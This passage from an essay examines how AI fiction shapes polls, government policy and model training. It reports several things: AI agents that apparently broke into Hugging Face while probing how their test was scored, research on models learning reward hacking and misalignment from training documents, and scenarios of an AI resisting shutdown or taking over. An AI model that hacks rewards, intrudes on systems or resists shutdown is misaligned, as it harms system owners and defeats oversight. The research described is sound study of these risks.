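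The disclosure of the break-in and Coxon's resignation were almost eight weeks apart, so asking Politico's question every week from June onwards could have shown whether fear rose after the first, after the second, or steadily throughout. The effect of fiction would still be hard to separate from that of the news, because the two may work together. For example, reading about the break-in might make fear of extinction 2 percentage points more common among people who have never come across a story about rebellious machines, and 10 points more common among people who have. The extra 8 points would depend on both the event and the story, and there would be no correct way to divide them between the two. An ordinary poll couldn't measure those 8 points either, because hardly any adults have never come across such a story.

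## How the stories reach officials, engineers and AI models

Polls count every adult equally, but a film that impresses one president could change policy more than one that impresses a million voters. Officials also leave records, which can show whether someone saw a film before acting. The records are less helpful for judging what the official would have done without the film, and the best guide to that is usually what the government was already doing.

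### Reagan and *WarGames*

On 8 June 1983, five days after *WarGames* opened, President Ronald Reagan met cabinet members and congressmen at the White House. He could not stop thinking about the film. Nobody else in the room had seen it, so he put down his notes, told them the plot and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* takes this account from *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

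Kaplan writes that General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, looked into the question and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers. Kaplan traced the directive to the film in a West Point talk that the Modern War Institute summarised.

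But specialists had been worried for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers, and the Defense Department opened a computer security centre in 1981. According to Kaplan, the film's writers had consulted Ware, so Reagan was partly hearing an old warning through the film. That same summer, young hackers from Milwaukee turned out to have broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Even without the film, somebody would probably have asked the generals Reagan's question before long.

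There is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question, and fair evidence that it sped up the directive. But the United States would probably have adopted such a policy even if Reagan had not seen the film.

NSDD-145 also addressed only half of the plot of *WarGames*. It dealt with people breaking into computers, as David Lightman does, but not with the decision to give a computer, WOPR, control of the missiles. The film made Reagan worry about hackers, but there is little sign that it made him worry about WOPR. MEL Magazine gives the film's star, Matthew Broderick, too much credit when it thanks him for the lack of accidental nuclear wars.

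### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). The AP published the remark on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

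Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the same remark as evidence that the film had "helped inspire" the order. Reed had not said that, and by saying "more" he implied that Biden was already worried.

The rest of Boak and O'Brien's report supports Reed's version. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. In June, before the film opened, he told a group of advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The possibility of such fakes led him to make labeling and watermarking AI-generated material a high priority. The order also built on commitments the White House had already obtained from technology companies.

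Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order without the film. The Entity imitates voices, so the film may have made that danger more vivid to him, but he had already heard a real AI voice imitation. Bostrom's good-story bias may affect accounts of policy as well as forecasts, because a film that alarmed the president makes a better story than two cabinet meetings.

### "Killer robots" and Terminators

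Human Rights Watch used the phrase "killer robots" in the title of a 2012 report, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it helped found, launched publicly the next year. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, mentions the effort to ban them as a case in which science fiction gave campaigners a story to tell.

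The name suggests that the campaigners expected a familiar image to help them, but it is weak evidence that the image did. Young and Carpenter found that the phrase made no significant difference to Americans' views. With a duller name, the campaign would have had the same moral arguments and probably much the same public support, though journalists might have given it less attention.

American defence officials also used the image of the Terminator, but for other purposes. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in an armed machine's mind. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. Selva's question is a reason for caution about such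 weapons. Reynolds worries that talk like Work's will make faster development seem safer, because no country wants to be without these weapons if its rivals have them.

People who want to ban autonomous weapons and people who fear falling behind in building them can both cite *The Terminator*. The film therefore probably doesn't determine anyone's policy, but it gives officials a quick way to explain the policy they prefer.

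### How AI became "super intelligence"

In September 2026 the American government adopted the word *superintelligence*, but wrote it as two words and changed its meaning. President Trump had wanted a new name for AI since at least July 2025, when he told a summit that he didn't like anything artificial and that the technology was "pure genius", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump wants to rename term ‘Artificial Intelligence’*.

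Trump then asked his social media followers to choose a replacement for "artificial intelligence". The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns* reports that "Extreme Intelligence" was also a candidate, and that "Supreme Intelligence" was dropped because it reminded people of the Supreme Court. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* reports that 65% of more than 50,000 people preferred "super" to "superior" in the final poll.

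Trump announced the result to the United Nations on 22 September. In the same speech he mocked people who say "that robots are going to attack us", according to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*. In choosing between *supreme*, *superior*, *extreme* and *super*, he was looking for a flattering adjective. Good and Vinge had used their similarly grand terms for something they thought might end humanity's control of its affairs, but Trump used his without that warning.

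On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, that the order tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. It applies to websites, reports, letters and policy documents, but agencies do not have to rewrite old ones. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name* (2026) that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and contains no penalties.

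Trump himself went further on 8 October, when he called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", according to News' *Trump calls users of term artificial intelligence the enemy* (2026). He later said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would make the new term mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal process and could violate the constitutional protection of free speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

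Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which for now applies the new term "super intelligence" to everything that the law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The definition appears to cover America.gov, a website that answers questions about government services, and a program that can only play chess, which is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

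In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts call the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. Confusion over the term could affect the debate about risk in either direction. People who hear that an agency has been using super intelligence to answer questions about passports may conclude that warnings about superintelligence were exaggerated, or that machines have already surpassed people. A pollster could test for these effects by asking half a sample about the risks of "artificial intelligence" and the other half about those of "super intelligence".

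Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. It is voluntary but more substantial than the renaming. According to Arnold & Porter, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. The monitoring is supposed to cover the models' alignment and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

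Both aims could have arisen without the influence of film. The accord came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and *alignment* is a term from technical research that no major film popularized. Fiction's contribution, if any, was probably to the public alarm that brought the executives to the White House.

### What engineers take from fiction

Joseph Engelberger, a founder of the industrial robot business, credited Asimov's stories with his interest in robots, and Asimov wrote the foreword to his book *Robotics in Practice* (1980). The stories made engineering look more attractive than *Frankenstein* did, since Asimov's engineers build useful machines with safeguards and fix the problems that arise. In 1961 Engelberger's company put its first robot to work in a General Motors factory, where it handled hot metal parts. But George Devol, who invented the machine, had applied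 for a patent in 1954, before he met Engelberger, so the robot arm would probably have existed without Asimov's stories, though Engelberger might have promoted it less enthusiastically.

The influence of *Her* on Sam Altman is more recent. When OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, he posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices Samantha in the film, then said that Altman had asked her the year before to voice the system and that she had refused. She thought one of its voices sounded eerily like her own. OpenAI said that the voice belonged to another actress and was not an imitation, but stopped using it.

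Apple released Siri two years before *Her* came out, so talking assistants did not depend on the film. Altman's post and his approach to Johansson are better evidence that the film influenced how OpenAI wanted its assistant to sound. He also seems to have taken the first half of the film as his model, because in the second half Samantha leaves and Theodore is alone again.

Both men chose which stories to connect themselves with, and a businessman has reason to prefer a charming account of his product's origins. Even so, the two cases show that science fiction can make people want to build intelligent machines as well as fear them.

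### Stories in the training data

Language models are trained on more science fiction than any engineer has read. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, a stage called *pretraining*. This text includes stories about HAL and Skynet, news about real systems, and research papers on how AI might deceive its makers. Then, in *post-training*, developers train the model to act as a helpful assistant.

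Some researchers suspect that this material affects how models behave. A model trained to continue text can also continue a character's part. If a prompt tells it that it is an AI and that someone is about to switch it off, it produces what its training has made likely for an AI in that position. If most of the AIs in its training text resist, it becomes more likely to produce resistance. Researchers call this effect *self-fulfilling misalignment*. It does not require the model to believe the stories or want to survive.

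In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested a version of the idea with invented documents about reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the trainers did not intend, as the system that stood the Lego brick on its end did. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as often doing this, and the other as never doing it. Neither set contained demonstrations. Models trained on the first set later did more reward hacking, although further training like that used for commercial models removed the most blatant cases.

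*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment comparing four models. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The baseline model learned from ordinary web text, and a second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

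They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, the model must design its own successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers wrote the added documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before post-training.

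| Training text | Questions that the added documents matched | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The third row is the most relevant to the worry that stories like *The Terminator* influence AI models. Training on millions of documents about misbehaving AIs raised the share of misaligned answers by six percentage points on the matching questions and did not raise it on the others. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so 51% does not indicate a general preference for misaligned answers, though an average can hide strong preferences on particular questions. Tice and colleagues' error margins cover different wordings of the prompt, not repeated training runs, so some of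 the six-point increase could be due to chance in training.

The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm, because its advantage also appeared on the held-back questions. But the filter was broad, flagging more than 9% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI as well as passages about villains like HAL. The added documents also mixed research papers and news articles with science fiction and film plots. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of novelists from that of journalists or safety researchers. Training one model without the fiction and another without the non-fiction would do that, and each would take roughly 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

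After giving all four models the same post-training and prompting them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the researchers found that the baseline model still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was also less misaligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. They also report that other ways of adding the same kind of material did cause a lasting increase in misalignment, so whether it raises or lowers misalignment seems to depend on details that novelists cannot control.

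Training on documents can also change a model's stated beliefs without changing much else. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) starts from the finding that models which learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways. The researchers trained a model on documents suggesting that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, hoping to reduce this wider misalignment. The model expressed the belief consistently, even in a debate, but the belief did not protect it from becoming misaligned. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable while the model was learning to do it worked much better.

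Stories are therefore a poor explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, and training that rewards high scores could make a model focus on scores whether or not it had read about Skynet.

### Should people stop publishing warnings?

If text about hostile AI makes models more hostile, people who warn about AI could be adding to the danger. This worry is a few years old. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2024 post in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether developers should remove discussion of misalignment from their training data.

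One more essay about misaligned AI would make no measurable difference to a model, but it might persuade a person who can do something about the problem. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to the training data of each of the two models that received extra documents. A long novel has perhaps 130,000 tokens, so each model received the equivalent of around 40,000 novels, all on one subject. The combined effect of everything written about AI could still matter, as the filtered model suggests, but no single author can change that by keeping quiet.

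Developers can limit how these warnings affect a model because they choose its training text. Filtering out the warnings helps, but it also removes material the model would need to assist with safety research. In this experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than filtering, and doing both gave similar results to adding the examples alone. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven standard tests of ability by at most four percentage points. The warnings could therefore stay online, and even in the training data, as long as developers added enough good examples.

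Authors who want to help could label their work so that a filter can find it, or describe what a trustworthy system would do in the situation they are warning about. Vicsek and Pinter wanted fiction to show more good futures so that people would have something to aim for. The documents that improved the models were more specific. They showed an AI that had the chance to deceive someone or gain power, and explained why it declined.

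## "It sounds like science fiction": how the imagery affects existential-risk arguments

People who warn about AI speak to audiences who already know stories like *The Terminator*, and these stories can affect listeners in two opposite ways. Some listeners assume that any argument resembling the film must be as silly as the film, and dismiss it before they have heard it. Others follow the argument more easily because they can already picture a machine turning on its makers.

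Both effects can turn up in one conversation. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked his guest, Kelsey Piper, whether the danger was "for real". Listeners could grasp roughly what the worry was from a few seconds of film. But Piper replied that such films had damaged work on AI risk because people who think of them find the whole idea ridiculous, according to skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who quotes her. Wilson, who wrote about trying to persuade friends and family, also found that they treated catastrophic risks as "far-fetched science fiction".

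### Fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. *Generalizing from fictional evidence* means drawing conclusions about the real world from things an author made up. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 write in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* that he coined the phrase in a 2003 talk.

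People can make this mistake without believing the film. As Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. But people still treat *The Terminator* as a historical case when they bring up the very clever AI that led to nuclear war in it.

Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly objected that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

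Bostrom had suggested correcting for good-story bias, but Yudkowsky thought no correction could turn a story into a forecast. A forecaster can list several possibilities and give each a probability, while a storyteller has to pick one. He parodied fiction written as a forecast, with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Each uncertain detail a storyteller picks makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten details, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

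He also thought that people who ask whether AI will put us in pods, as in *The Matrix*, have skipped most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities. If there were 1,024 equally likely futures, singling out one would take ten pieces of evidence, each ruling out half of the futures that remained. Someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true is acting as if nine of those pieces had already narrowed the futures to two.

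Neither believers in AI risk nor those who dismiss it can use Skynet as evidence. It attacks only because the screenwriters wanted it to, so its attack doesn't show whether a real AI would attack anyone. A dismisser could reply that most things in science fiction never happen. That is true, and it is a fair reason to start out doubtful, but not a reason to stop listening. Jules Verne sent three men around the moon in a novel about a century before three astronauts made the trip, and finding out whether it was possible required studying rockets.

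Yudkowsky was too confident about the psychology. He cited experiments in which glimpsing a single word shifted people's probability estimates, and asked how much more a two-hour film must distort their judgment. Researchers have since failed to reproduce many experiments of this kind, and surveys have not found that frequent viewers of science fiction are more afraid of AI. His complaint that films determine which questions people ask has better support. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy, and the Hungarian students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed also named films when asked to imagine a bad future.

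### Denying the likeness

Many people who work on AI risk respond by saying that the risk is nothing like the films. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. She insists that real AI systems are not malevolent. To give people something else to picture, the institute helped run a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, until somebody commits a murder.

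In 2018 the podcaster Sam Harris told Yudkowsky that the idea of spontaneously malicious AI was a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky agreed and said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who illustrated every article with the Terminator.

The denial is accurate about some films. In *The Matrix*, an agent of the machines compares humanity to a plague. But as skluug points out, Skynet attacks to protect itself, not because it hates anyone. A speaker who says that AI risk is not like *The Terminator* and then explains that a machine might resist being switched off may leave listeners wondering what the difference is.

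Trying to avoid the comparison can also distort the argument. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. He drew partly on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and Matthews took this to mean that they would be good at persuading people. Christiano later said this was a mistake. He had meant influence over resources of every kind, with control of the military as a central example, which is much closer to Skynet.

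### Admitting it

skluug would have answered Yglesias with a yes. Leaving out the time travel, the danger in *The Terminator* is the one that worries researchers, a powerful AI that does not share people's goals. skluug thinks it is dishonest to deny a real likeness because it is embarrassing, and also short-sighted. People find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, so anyone who fears extinction will sound silly to them whatever else they say.

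One objection is that the war in the films is a fairly even fight, whereas a superintelligence might win without a fight. skluug replies that speakers should then call the real danger worse than *The Terminator* rather than unlike it.

In a weaker argument, skluug claims that there are so many popular stories about rogue AI because the idea is plausible. But implausible ideas can also be popular in fiction, as the many stories about zombies show.

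skluug's best precedent is the effort to protect the Earth from asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord recalled that a comet struck Jupiter, that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then made a splash, and that this coincided with political support for the work. It is an encouraging example, but people had just seen a real impact on the news, so the films may deserve only part of the credit. Ord himself was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

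Admitting the likeness has a drawback that skluug does not discuss. Someone who accepts that AI risk is like *The Terminator* may also believe the film's ending, in which people crush the machine in a press. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* describes how people fixate on one detailed scenario, often the one they find least plausible, and *The Terminator* provides plenty of detail. Yglesias would have learned more from a more specific answer than Piper's or skluug's. A machine might well resist shutdown, as Skynet does, but it would not need robot soldiers, and people might not get a second chance to stop it.

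### Writing a new story

Two works from 2025 present their own scenarios instead of relying on the films. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a few years in which AI takes over more and more of the research at a fictional company. In one ending, the company slows down and people keep control, while in the other, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is mainly an argument, but it includes a story about an AI that escapes its makers and wipes out humanity.

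Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to answer people who can't see how software could kill anybody. One possible route is enough for this, even an unlikely one. They do not offer the story as evidence or predict that events will follow it, so Yudkowsky had not necessarily changed his mind since 2007.

Readers may judge the argument for AI risk by the story used to illustrate it, but showing that one scenario is improbable does not show that the overall danger is small. Suppose there are twenty ways AI could cause a catastrophe, no two of which could both happen, and each has a 1% chance. A reader who looked at them one by one would be right to call each far-fetched, but the chance that one of them will happen is 20%. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones.

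Detail can also give readers more to argue with. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, one on science funding and one on satellites, in which people explored a personalised simulation of a long-term risk with an AI program. In both experiments, the simulation made the risk feel closer than a text written by experts did, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but it changed people's attitudes less consistently. Specific details made the scenarios "vivid, but also contestable". A reader of *AI 2027* may likewise dispute one of its dates and feel that this refutes the whole argument.

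### Focus groups before and after the break-in

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of tests in which groups of conservative and liberal men and women used dials to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI risk. On 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

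By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, more had come out about the break-in at Hugging Face, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

Participants in the second round also mentioned *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, episodes of *Star Trek* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which lorries come to life and kill people. Engagious thinks they may have mentioned films because the new script also acknowledged that AI risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. This acknowledgement could itself have made the warning more believable, since listeners may trust a speaker who raises the obvious objection first. Comparing the two rounds does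 not separate this effect from that of the break-in. Engagious gives no scores or number of participants, so it is hard to tell how large the combined effect was.

The August groups show that people can compare a danger to *Maximum Overdrive* and still take it seriously, which is evidence against the fear that any resemblance to a film ruins the argument. This doesn't mean that their new opinion was well founded. The break-in showed that AI agents can do serious things nobody told them to do, but that falls far short of showing that they could end humanity, and a vivid true story can mislead people about probabilities as easily as a vivid film can.

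### Jobs before extinction

The participants in July, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, supported all six policies that Engagious described, including a "kill switch" and compulsory reports of worrying incidents. Campaigners for such policies may therefore not need to talk about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners would do better to talk about jobs and children.

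In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

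This method shows which messages people prefer, not whether any of them works. Someone who would sign petitions about both jobs and extinction still has to choose between them. The researchers also didn't ask what people believed, and someone may think extinction quite likely but doubt that a letter to Congress would prevent it. A thousand people are enough to rank 18 messages fairly precisely, but three messages are only a small sample of a theme. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it greatly lowered its theme's average.

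Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result. Reminders of death make people defensive, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then put them off. People underestimate exponential growth, which makes the pace of *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. And people respond best to things they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

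Their own example of a successful film counts against the first explanation. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reminded viewers of death for much of its length, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that mobilised the public. They explain that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so nuclear war did not seem remote. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why all the death in the film failed to drive people away.

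If the main obstacle is that the risk seems remote, a real incident should help, as Engagious thought it did. Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages nine months before the break-in, so the ranking might be different now. Campaigners also do not have to choose a single theme, since apocalyptic warnings did not displace concern about present harms in experiments publicised by the University of Zurich.

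### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

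In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people had to choose one of seven ranges, so it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most people did not change their answers, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their answers most.

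| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

In all, 29 people raised their estimates and six lowered them, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote both the book and the study. The fall among experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance.

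The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and they put the risk at about 50% before it started. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey, though that question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. People who thought the subject was science fiction probably stayed at home. The study is therefore fair evidence that a live event can shift the views of interested newcomers, but it provides almost no evidence about people who would dismiss the argument without hearing it.

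### Fear, victims and a decoy

Reading a short argument changes people's estimates of AI risk only slightly on average. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rise for the genuine arguments was about 1.3%.

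One of the eleven arguments was merely that AI might contribute a lot to music, and was included as a decoy. It persuaded people less than most of the others did, but they rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity. Such ratings are evidently a poor guide to what persuades people. In an earlier round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them.

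The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, which more closely resemble the films, ranked lower. This ranking is consistent with the idea that a resemblance to films puts people off, but AI Impacts did not test that explanation and there could be many others.

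An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all. A commenter suggested that it may have reassured respondents, because it gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, while the average respondent had started at 24%.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one emphasising efforts to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or nothing on the subject. The frightening article raised perceptions of risk most. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers also found it less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

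The frightening article's loss of credibility looks like the same conflict that film imagery creates, in which the more frightening version is also easier to disbelieve. That article still won the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one increased it most, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Johanna, who did the study for a master's degree at Oxford, asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could have made the difference.

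The post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Some stories described one victim and others gave statistics. All of them increased concern, but the stories about one victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The difference, 0.06 on the study's scale of concern, was statistically significant but small. (A chart caption in the post gives the opposite result, presumably by mistake.)

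Human extinction has no identifiable victim yet, so a writer who wants one has to invent somebody. In Ward's study, inventing a victim did not obviously make a story less compelling. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. But the nerve agent may explain the story's effect, since it would frighten people in any setting.

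### The test that is missing

None of these studies isolates the effect of sounding like science fiction, and nobody appears to have published a randomised test of the same existential-risk argument with and without a reference to science fiction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, randomly gave AI experts one of four readings, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a sober explanation by Stuart Russell. The readings have different authors and make different arguments, so any difference in the experts' reactions would have several possible causes.

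In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 718 Americans to read about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that either did or did not describe the software in human terms. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while its counterpart said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions, and on the other it was inconclusive. This suggests that a passing mention of Skynet may not have much effect either, though a photograph of the Terminator is a stronger cue than the wording tested here.

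Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading can change minds. It was unclear whether they worried more about people losing control of AI, a concern central to the existential-risk argument. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which would have made a change harder to detect.

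The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could give everyone the same article about AI risk, but add a picture of the Terminator, like those editors used with the Future of Life Institute's work, to some copies at random. They would then ask readers to estimate how likely the danger was and explain the argument in their own words. If the picture makes people dismiss the argument without considering it, those who saw it should give lower estimates and remember less of the reasoning. If it helps them follow the argument, they should remember more, though some may recall a machine that hates people when the article described one that was indifferent to them. Two more groups could read the article with an added opening sentence, which would deny the likeness to *The Terminator* for one group and admit it for the other, to test Piper's answer against skluug's.

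## Arguments that explain the fear away

Many critics of the existential-risk argument explain why people find it convincing instead of disputing its four steps. Some say that people panic about every new technology. Others say that the singularity is a religious belief expressed in technical language, or that AI companies profit from talk of doom. These explanations are partly true, but they don't show that the argument is wrong, because people can believe something true for a bad reason.

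### The "electronic brain"

People have feared new machines many times, and the disasters they feared did not come. The alarm about AI sounds much like those earlier alarms. Computers are the closest precedent, because journalists were describing them as superhuman brains in 1946.

In February 1946, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer they had built for the US Army. According to *ENIAC*, Martin's (1995) study of the press coverage, the machine added 5,000 numbers in a second, then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, when the shell would have taken 30 to reach its target. Journalists called it a "wonder brain", a "robot brain" and a "mathematical Frankenstein", and one headline claimed that it thought faster than Einstein.

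In November 1946, Lord Mountbatten told a dinner of radio engineers in London that machines would soon exercise choice and judgment, and that people were facing "a revolution of the mind". *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946) reported his speech in the *Press*, the newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that had printed Butler's letter about machines in 1863.

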